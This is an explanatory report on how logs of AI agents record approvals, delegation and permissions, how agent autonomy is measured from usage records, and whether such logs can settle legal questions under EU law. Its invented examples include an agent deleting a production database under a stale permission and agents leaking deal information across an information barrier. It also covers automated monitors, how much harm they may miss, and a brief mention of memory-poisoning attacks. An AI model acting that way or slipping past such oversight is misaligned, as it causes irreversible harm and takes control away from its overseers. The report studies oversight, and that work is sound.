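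Records of one agent calling another can show delegation more fully. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains both agents' identities, the task, the permissions used, the outcome and a link to the caller's span. In the example, an investigator could use this record to identify the planning agent directly. But the record has no field for the person who started the work, so finding the finance employee would require another record. It also lists permissions without showing who granted them or when.

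The sample also allows only one parent, but Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge. If the maintenance agent had combined a request from finance with one from the legal department, a single parent field would record only one of them.

### Who writes the approval into the log

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft standard on agent authorisation. According to Zhao, the draft has seven minimum audit fields, which include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does ask for those arguments.

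The draft also distinguishes a confirmation, which is a click in the agent's own interface, from an authorisation, which is a permission (a "grant") that a separate server issues and records. Under the draft, a confirmation is enough only if it is tied to a grant.

Zhao illustrates the difference with two invented log entries for emails with attachments. Both contain the agent, the user, the recipient and a fingerprint of the attached file. One also contains a grant number, g-5531, which an investigator can look up on the server. The other instead contains a note that the user confirmed the email in the chat window. The entries look equally thorough, but the only evidence of approval in the second case comes from the agent's own log.

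Inconsistent clocks can also make events appear out of order. In Zhao's first example, the server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11 and the agent recorded the email at 10:02:14. If the agent's clock had been five seconds slow, the email would appear to have gone out before the approval. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the difficulties of reporting on systems with several components.

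They also describe a problem with agents that operate a web browser. The log may record that someone clicked on a certain region of a page, but the investigator needs to know that the click was on the "approve" button. Unless the software translates the region into the name of the button, the investigator may not recognise the click as an approval.

### How long the log lasts

Six months can be too short even for a simple case. Suppose the company in the example deletes each log entry after exactly six months. The entry for Priya's saved rule disappears on 20 February 2027, while the entry for the deletion command lasts until 14 March. An investigator who arrives on 1 March will find the command but not the rule that permitted it. Copying the rule and its date into the entry for each command would solve this. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly worry that the first entries for a gradual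 attack, such as one that plants false notes in an agent's memory, may be gone before anyone notices the attack.

A full log of an agent's work can include customers' messages, employees' files and passwords, and data-protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold. Records of approvals and permissions are much smaller than full transcripts and usually less sensitive, so a company could reasonably keep them for longer.

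Some companies buy access to AI models under zero-retention contracts, in which the model provider agrees not to store prompts and answers after processing them. This can protect medical records or trade secrets, but it leaves the provider with no transcript to hand over after an incident, so investigators have to rely on whatever the deployer kept.

### Several companies, several logs

Without such a contract, the evidence may still be scattered. In the database example, the model provider may have the prompt and the command the model proposed. The company has the agent software's log, including any approval. If another firm hosts the database, that firm's log shows which account ran the command. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a general problem with agents, where no single log captures the whole decision.

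Articles 19 and 26(6) don't solve this, since they cover only the logs each company controls. A deployer could keep every log it has and still lack the model provider's part. Someone who obtained all three logs would also need a shared identifier to match the entries. In another of Zhao's invented cases, the agent's entry for an email lacks this identifier, and a storage migration has destroyed an hour of the authorisation server's log. No surviving record shows whether a person approved the email.

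For systems with several agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that assigns work to the agents) responsible for keeping records coherent, including those that cross organisational boundaries. It also recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and that they let users inspect what an agent did for them.

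Putting one party in charge makes sense if a company runs all its agents on one platform. Responsibility is less clear if the planning agent belongs to an outside accounting firm and contacts the maintenance agent directly, because the two may not share an orchestration layer. American guidance has a different gap. According to Zhao, AI 300-1, a draft on documentation from the US standards agency NIST, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. It therefore doesn't cover approval gates and delegation rules, which are part of the system.

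### Agents on personal computers

When someone runs an agent on their own computer, there may be no company with a log. Zhang argues that the AI Act's logging rules implicitly assume a central provider, and that the user of a home agent has to act as provider, deployer and overseer at once. But the Act's definition of a deployer, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, excludes people who use an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity, so the deployer's duty to keep logs doesn't apply to them.

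Zhang proposes a remedy called PunkGo, a program that controls what agents can do on the user's computer and logs their actions, including requests that wait for a person's approval. In Zhang's tests, it handled a typical action in under 1.3 milliseconds and managed about 400 actions per second. These are the developer's own measurements, but they suggest that speed is not a major obstacle to detailed logging on a personal computer.

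A bigger difficulty is that the log may not be independent. PunkGo is meant to stop agents from altering the record of their actions, but it doesn't protect against a person with full administrator access, who can stop the program or rewrite the stored data. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. If the owner and a victim disagree about whether the agent acted alone, the only log may be one that the owner could have changed.

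## Can autonomy be measured from usage records?

Usage records can show how long an agent worked before it stopped and how often its users approved or interrupted what it did. None of these numbers measures autonomy by itself, and which of two sessions looks more autonomous can easily depend on which number is used. The companies that make the agents have the best data, and outsiders can check very little of it.

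### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's February 2026 study used records from Claude Code, its own product, and from its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API data covers the agents of thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls.

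For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the customer data. Claude classified the records, and the company checked the classifications against internal data where possible. The system then grouped similar tool calls into clusters and dropped any cluster with too few calls or customers. This protects customers, but an unusual agent with only one owner won't appear in those results, however independently it works.

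### How long a turn lasts

Turn length is the simplest of the measures. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

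The 99.9th percentile of turn length depends heavily on who is using the product. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users made as many turns as existing users but no long ones, only one turn in 2,000 would exceed the old 99.9th percentile, and the percentile would fall even though nobody had changed how they worked. Anthropic thinks something like this may explain part of the decline, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. A small group of heavy users could likewise have produced much of the earlier rise.

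Turn length also depends on speed as well as independence. Anthropic offers a mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in that mode, though the agent would make the same decisions. Splitting the work among several agents also shortens turns, while a slow computer lengthens them.

### Approvals and interruptions

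Anthropic also counted how often users switched on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

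That is plausible, but the numbers also fit other explanations. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, and we can't tell from the averages whether individual users changed their habits.

The higher interruption rate might also come from longer turns. If experienced users' turns ran twice as long, the same rate of interruptions per minute would raise the share of interrupted turns from 5% to nearly 10%, with no increase in vigilance. Users also interrupt for reasons other than supervision. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already got enough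 help to carry on alone.

The agent also stops itself, more often than users interrupt it. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% of stops it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic interprets these stops as the agent limiting its own autonomy, but concedes that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

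Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded. The average number of interventions per session can fall because people trust the agent more, the agent needs less help, or sessions get shorter.

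Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its evidence comes overwhelmingly from programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. As Anthropic acknowledges, checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it.

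The later change in Claude Code's defaults also makes it hard to compare auto-approval rates over time. Now that terminal sessions start in auto mode, a beginner who never changes the settings could count as someone who has given the agent more independence.

### Two sessions, ranked both ways

Suppose Lena and Tom both use a coding agent. Lena has it ask before every action. It asks to run the test suite, she approves, and she goes to lunch. The tests take 40 minutes, and then the agent reports that they passed. Tom switches on full auto-approval and asks the agent to tidy up an old project. It deletes some files and rewrites others in three turns of four minutes each. He watches the screen throughout and interrupts twice.

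| | Lena's tests | Tom's clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turn | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Actions a person approved | 1 of 1 | 0 of 60 |
| Turns the user interrupted | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

Lena's agent was ten times as autonomous as Tom's if measured by turn length, but measured by approval rate, hers had no autonomy and his had complete autonomy. The approval rate is more accurate here, because Tom's agent chose 60 steps itself while Lena's mostly waited for a program to finish. But it doesn't show that Tom could have stopped any of those steps within seconds, or that nobody was watching Lena's agent.

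Waits like Lena's do happen. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of coding agents at companies that use Jellyfish's software, describes one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output.

Commercial dashboards can add a third ranking. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* rates developers from 0 to 100 by how often they run sessions with ten or more tool calls. Tom's session would count towards his score, but Lena's wouldn't count towards hers. Tom's would count even if he had approved all 60 actions by hand, so the score measures how much work people give to agents rather than how autonomously the agents do it.

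### What the API traffic shows

Claude rated each tool call sampled from the public API from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating independently. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Claude had no fixed criteria for each number, so Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with one another. Some of the most alarming clusters of tool calls, such as credential theft disguised as normal development, were probably security tests.

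Claude also judged that 73% of the calls had a human involved in some way, that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. When staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none, for example because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. However, the bound covers only what Anthropic can see, and a customer's own checks may leave no sign in the API request. The true share of human involvement could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

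These are also percentages of tool calls, which can be very different from percentages of agents. If one supervised coding agent makes 90 calls and ten unsupervised booking agents make one call each, a human is involved in 90% of the calls but with only one of the 11 agents. Anthropic says its sample overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row, and nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering.

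### A partial replication

A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It is a useful follow-up but not independent confirmation, because Anthropic was again analyzing its own records.

Jellyfish Research comes closer to an independent replication, because it collected Claude Code's activity records from the companies that use the agent rather than from Anthropic. It found a median duration of one minute, but its formula adds one minute to the difference between start and end, so one minute is the shortest duration it can report. The similarity to Anthropic's figure of 45 seconds therefore shows only that most uses are brief.

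Jellyfish's 99.9th percentile turn length was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's. However, Jellyfish's trend data are from the spring of 2026, when newer models were available, and its customers are companies, while Anthropic's data include hobbyists. The two also define a turn differently. Jellyfish marks a turn's boundaries by human input and includes idle gaps. The longer turns therefore don't necessarily mean that agents had become twice as independent.

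Jellyfish also reports that in 83% of the longest turns, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Part of this gap comes from the length of the turns, because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a 94-minute one. Interrupting the agent and giving it more information look the same in Jellyfish's data, and the analysis has no figures on auto-approval. Anthropic's finding that auto-approval and interruptions rise together therefore still lacks an independent test.

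### Do users hold their agents back?

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. The evidence for this gap is weak, but if it is real, users could safely give agents more freedom without any improvement in the models, and autonomy could rise quickly.

The 42-minute turns measure the agent's running time, while METR's five-hour tasks are measured by how long a person would take, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If the agent worked ten times as fast as a person, it would do seven hours of human work in 42 minutes, more than METR's five, and there would be no gap. The factor of ten is invented, but without the real one, nobody can tell from these figures whether the gap exists.

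The smooth growth of the longest turns is better evidence, but the curve could be smooth even if capability were driving it, because people take up a new model gradually. Jellyfish Research did see a jump when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, with the longest turns on that model rising above 150 minutes. They then settled near 90, within the range of 70 to 100 minutes that Jellyfish had found for Opus 4.6. So Jellyfish's claim that the new model increased running times holds mainly for the first weeks, when enthusiasts were probably trying it out.

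The results from Anthropic's own staff arguably suggest the opposite. Staff intervened less as the agent succeeded more, as one would expect if they were adjusting their trust to what the agent can do. Short turns don't show that users are restricting the agent either, because small tasks such as fixing a typo don't need long ones.

An overhang is possible because autonomy is partly a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue, and a cautious default could easily hold back a capable model. But that doesn't show how large the gap is or which tasks it affects, and usage records alone can't settle this because users choose which jobs to hand over. A good test would be for a company to give randomly chosen users fewer approval prompts and compare the errors and damage on similar tasks. If the group with fewer prompts did no worse, it would be fair to conclude that the prompts had been restricting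 an agent that could manage without them.

### Reading the code instead

Another approach doesn't need usage records at all. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspected the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They never ran the applications. They rated each one as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

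- actions: whether it can only talk, use set tools or run any code it writes
- environment: how well the software is sealed off from the computer it runs on
- orchestration: whether the exchanges between agents follow a fixed order, have a limit or can go on indefinitely
- human involvement: whether it always consults a person, does so only about when to stop, or never does
- observability: whether people can see what it is doing

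For most attributes, the raters looked for particular settings, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, and eight got it for actions because they could run arbitrary code. All ten kept logs or showed users what was happening.

Three researchers rated every application. Their overall agreement was substantial (kappa = 0.64), but their agreement on actions was much lower (kappa = 0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools or a second framework. This is a serious weakness because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much harm it can do.

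The settings can also mislead. Under "always", an agent with an automatic reply may carry on after a delay if nobody answers. An application can also have one agent that consults the user and several others that never do, a difference that a single rating can hide. Cihon and colleagues describe two of their applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, this way, yet they put Dream Team at the highest level of autonomy for human involvement and GraphRAG at the lowest, perhaps because the person is a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG.

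Code inspection measures theoretical autonomy, while usage records are evidence of effective autonomy. Someone who inspected Claude Code would find all its permission modes but not which one Tom had chosen. But inspection takes few resources, is possible before release, and can be done by anyone if the software is open source. It may also predict use fairly well, since Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults. One exception was Composio, which consistently let agents run code outside the protected environment.

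### The laboratories' figures on their own research

In September 2026, two companies published figures on how independently agents do the companies' own AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype index that uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put none of the work it measured at AL5.

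Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. Work that nobody wrote about would be hard to capture this way. The figure of 26% for work that Claude "leads" is also sensitive to errors in separating AL3 from AL4. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, so at least 64% was rated AL3. If the models had wrongly moved one in ten of those tasks up a level, the "leads" figure would have gained more than six percentage points. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. However, a constant bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the upward trend is more believable than the 26% figure itself.

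The same release has figures on supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. These figures show that it was nearly always other software that was in a position to stop an agent. They don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

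OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, as in METR's task-length measure, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI doesn't define an intervention, so telling the agent where to find a file and rescuing it from a hopeless approach might each count as one.

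OpenAI reports that for every eight-hour day its researchers worked, their agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours. This figure is less informative about autonomy, because a researcher could reach that total with a few closely supervised agents or by leaving one to run all day and night.

Anthropic's finding that Claude is in the lead and OpenAI's finding that its agents keep needing help may be compatible. AL4 allows for human supervision, so a task with one or two interventions might well qualify as one that Claude "leads". To compare how independent their agents are, the companies would have to apply the same definitions to similar tasks.

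### Who could check the figures?

Outsiders can run some checks. Anthropic published the instructions it gave Claude for classifying tool calls, so a company that runs agents could apply them to its own logs and have people rate a sample of the same calls. A customer can also see approvals and reviews that Anthropic can't. But it can check only its own traffic, and nobody outside the laboratories can rerun their analyses of internal research.

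An evaluator needs access to usage records to measure autonomy from them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams and would monitor metrics like those in the post.

METR's earlier work shows why this could be worthwhile. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of model use. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing and detail of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Later that year, with much fuller access, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it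 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Giving an outside reviewer access to internal data doesn't let everyone else check the result, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. That is a different question from how independently AI works, but it draws on the same sort of internal data. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and describe the gaps. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,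 and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

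## Can a log prove what a court or regulator needs to know?

A log can prove only the facts that someone designed it to record, and legal questions often depend on other facts. An ordinary log will show that an agent deleted a table at 14:13, but it usually won't show whether anyone could have stopped the deletion or whether the permission for it was still valid. A court can still look for those facts in contracts, settings and testimony, but the result then depends more on people's memories and on who has to prove what.

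### Where the law depends on autonomy

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy". The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contract penalties and human oversight, stresses that Article 14 requires someone to be able to override the system but not to be present. A regulator would therefore ask what a person could have done, and a list of the agent's actions is only indirect evidence of that. The article doesn't apply before December 2027. Until then, according to the paper, contracts will determine whether a human fallback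 is real, if anything does.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether this right applies depends partly on whether a human took part in the decision at all. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which calculated a score for a bank that formally made the loan decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

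Suppose the recruiter described earlier, who approves every shortlist an agent proposes, has accepted the agent's ranking 995 times out of 1,000. Each log entry accurately records a human approval, but together they suggest that the agent may be making the decisions. They don't prove this, since she might have checked every ranking and found nearly all of them sensible. If the log contains her approvals but not the rankings she saw, nobody can work out how often she disagreed.

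Data-protection authorities have started to apply similar thinking to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's authority has adopted a rule of thumb from security engineering that an agent shouldn't, without human oversight, combine processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. An inspector checking this would need a record of all three and of what the oversight consisted of.

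When an agent causes a loss, a court may also have to decide whether it stayed within its authority and, if it didn't, who pays. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the protocols connecting agents to tools and to one another can establish technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted it authority. For example, a password that opens the payment system doesn't show that the finance director agreed to a payment. The paper proposes registering each agent to an identified legal person, but lists empirical validation of this design among the open questions.

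Companies have had little success blaming the software itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. These rulings leave open how to divide responsibility among the developer, the company using the system and the employee who operated it.

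### The Product Liability Directive

For some kinds of harm, the EU has made it easier to sue without a good log. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and software now counts as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. That date comes from a correction published in May 2026, and some summaries, including Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, instead say after 9 December. The old rules still cover products marketed before 9 December, so there is no gap between the two.

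An agent that was on sale in November 2026 therefore stays under the old directive, although Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new one. Member states must also pass their own laws, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so. In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

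A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if, despite the disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

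The directive deals more clearly with developers that withhold a log than with developers that never kept one. Suppose an agent on Maria's home computer deletes her family photos. If the developer has a log of the run and refuses to hand it over, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the developer never recorded which permission the agent was using, it has nothing to disclose, and that presumption probably doesn't apply. Maria would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty in proving a case, which requires her to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

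Someone's approval of the deletion also wouldn't necessarily reduce the developer's liability. If the product was defective, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so it wouldn't help the developer that Maria's brother had clicked "approve". If Maria had clicked it herself, the court could reduce her compensation because of her own fault, and would want to know what the approval screen had shown her.

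But only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. A company whose agent wiped its customer database can't claim. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent whose out-of-date information costs a client money, but a purely financial loss doesn't seem to be covered, and neither does a rejected job application.

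Claims like these fall under contracts and other national or EU rules. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill some of the gaps but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). The UK is considering a change similar to the EU's product rules. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

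The time limits for claims are much longer than the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs. An injured person has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. A provider that deletes its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act and no longer have them when an injured person sues.

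### Janssen's criterion

Keeping a log for ten years is of little use if it can't answer the question in dispute. Jeroen Janssen, in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for this. A record answers a yes-or-no question if some procedure, applied to the record, gives the true answer in every case the question covers. In symbols, if E is the record and D the true answer, there must be a function f such that

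f(E) = D

If two different histories would leave the same record, but the answer to a court's or regulator's question would differ between them, no method can determine the answer from that record alone. The maintenance agent's log line from 14 September would look the same whether the engineer Priya had approved the command or was asleep, so even an expert couldn't tell from that line alone whether she had approved it.

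According to Janssen, a record needs two things to answer a question of this kind. It must sort events into the categories the law uses, which he calls typing. "Sent file 88 to server 12" might have to become "sent health data to an outside company". It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as which permission a command used or which document a message drew on. He applies this to four questions:

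| Question | What a bare log shows | What the record would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The agent sent something | The legal category of the data, and whether the channel leads outside |
| Was a human able to intervene? | The action ran | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | One agent read a file, another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
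| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The agent used a permission | The grant, its scope, any revocation, and its validity at that moment |

The table is more convincing than the general rule. Janssen's criterion is that a record needs both typing and a relation for every question in its scope, but the additions he lists for the first question are only categories, and his plan for an experiment mentions questions that depend on typing alone. It would be safer to say that a record needs whichever categories and relations the particular question requires.

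The criterion also excludes judgements about patterns over many cases, such as whether a system discriminates. It probably excludes the SCHUFA test too, since whether a lender draws strongly on a score seems to depend on how much weight it usually gives the score. A log could therefore meet Janssen's criterion for every approval without settling the GDPR question.

### Was a human able to intervene?

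Suppose the company says that Omar, the engineer on duty, could have stopped the deletion at 14:13:07. To check this, an investigator needs to know whether Omar had the authority to stop that run and when he learned of the command. If the agent displayed it to him at 14:12:52, he had 15 seconds. If the first alert reached him at 14:13:10, he had none, however prominent the stop button was. In rough terms, he could intervene only if

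time of irreversible harm − time of alert > time needed to understand and act

A good log can supply both times on the left. The time on the right depends on how clear the alert was, how well Omar knew the database and what else he was doing. Janssen treats the question as one of fact, but he requires a "usable" window, and whether 15 seconds was usable is partly a judgement. The court would have to make that judgement even with an excellent log.

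For many agents, intervening in each action isn't realistic. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she reviewed each item, and would notice some harms too late if she looked only at overall patterns. The paper proposes that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the logs and the agent's justifications afterwards and revise the rules.

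The evidence of oversight would then be quite different, because an investigator would ask which version of her rules was in force, whether an escalation condition applied, and whether the agent handed the matter over. Baum and colleagues think this approach is arguably in line with Article 14. But they intend it to complement intervention while the agent is running, and a company that offered only rules set in advance would struggle to meet the article's requirement that people be able to stop the system.

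### Was delegated authority valid when used?

Janssen breaks this question into parts that a log can record fairly well. Someone must have granted the authority and no one may have revoked it, the action must have been within its scope, and the authority must still have been valid when it was used. Timing can be decisive. If Priya had withdrawn her saved permission at 14:13:05 but the agent was working from a copy loaded that morning, the software would have accepted the command two seconds later even though the agent no longer had authority.

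The scope of a permission is harder to prove. The rule Priya saved while working on a test database may have covered every database. She presumably meant only the test one, and her employer may never have allowed her to authorise deletions on the real one. A complete log would show what the software permitted, but a court or regulator would need her testimony to decide what she meant, and the company's internal rules to decide what she had the power to permit.

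### Two agents and an information barrier

Janssen's best example is an organisation that must keep confidential deal information from its traders. Agent A is allowed to read the deal documents, and Agent B is allowed to message the trading desk. Both agents stay within their permissions, so checking each action separately reveals nothing wrong. The information barrier has failed only if something A read reached the desk through B's message.

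An ordinary log would show a permitted read and a permitted send. To show whether information crossed the barrier, the log would also have to record that the deal room and the desk are on opposite sides of it and track the information between them. One method is to label data when an agent reads it and attach the same label to everything the agent produces from it. If A writes a note about a possible takeover and B quotes it in a message, the message also carries the label.

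This works only where the software can follow the data. Suppose A reads the documents and writes a summary, "strong interest in the shipping sector", to a shared memory, and the label is lost. B's message would then look clean even if it drew on that summary. Janssen concedes that his approach misses such summaries, tools whose workings are hidden, whatever happens inside the model, and information that a person reads on one screen and types into another. A stricter definition of the barrier requires that B's message would have been the same if the deal documents had been different. Even a perfect log of one run isn't enough to establish that, because it requires a comparison with another run or knowledge of how the system works.

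### Why a tamper-proof log may prove nothing about oversight

Many products protect logs by adding to each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. This helps guard against a company rewriting its records after an accident. For the log line about the deleted customers, it would prove that nobody had altered the entry since the software wrote it. The line would still fit the same explanations as before, because the fingerprint does not show who approved the command or whether the entry was accurate when written.

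Janssen predicts that adding more log entries without categories and relations will help less and less. This is plausible, because ten thousand more lines about commands that ran wouldn't show whether Omar had received an alert.

Janssen's report has a single author and no experimental results, and he claims only to give a necessary condition. A record can meet his criterion and still be incomplete or dishonest, and a well-documented overseer can still be incompetent. Janssen plans to give the same cases to three groups of experts, but he hasn't recruited anyone yet. One group will receive bare logs, another will also see where information came from, and the last will receive records with both legal categories and relations. If the group with bare logs does as well as the last group on questions about relations, he will accept that the criterion is false or trivial. The fullest records may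 also simply contain the answers, in which case the experiment would only test whether the experts can read them.

### What an approval proves

Suppose the log shows that Priya clicked "approve" nine seconds before the deletion. This is good evidence that she had a chance to refuse, but much weaker evidence that she understood what she was approving. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that suit the role. A click is mainly evidence of the first, and only if "reject" would have stopped the command.

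A fuller record would help. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, discusses what an organisation could still show six months after a doctor overruled an AI's recommendation. It suggests recording what the doctor saw, the confidence score on the screen, the model version and the context available. Priya's record would also include how long the command was on her screen, though that time can discredit an approval more easily than support one, because she may have been away from the screen during a long pause.

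People also tend to trust automated suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Article 14 names this bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) objects that this duty falls only on providers, although the deployer is responsible for organising the oversight. If Priya gets 300 requests a day, her employer can reduce the number more easily than the developer can. The paper also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce, because awareness of a bias is difficult to prove.

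An alternative is to test the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of checks, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A company could, for instance, mix 20 harmful commands into the requests its engineers see in a safe copy of the system. A recorded approval deserves some weight if the engineers reject 19 of them, and very little if they reject three. A court would learn much more about the approval process from this test than from another thousand clicks, though it still wouldn't learn what Priya was thinking on 14 September.

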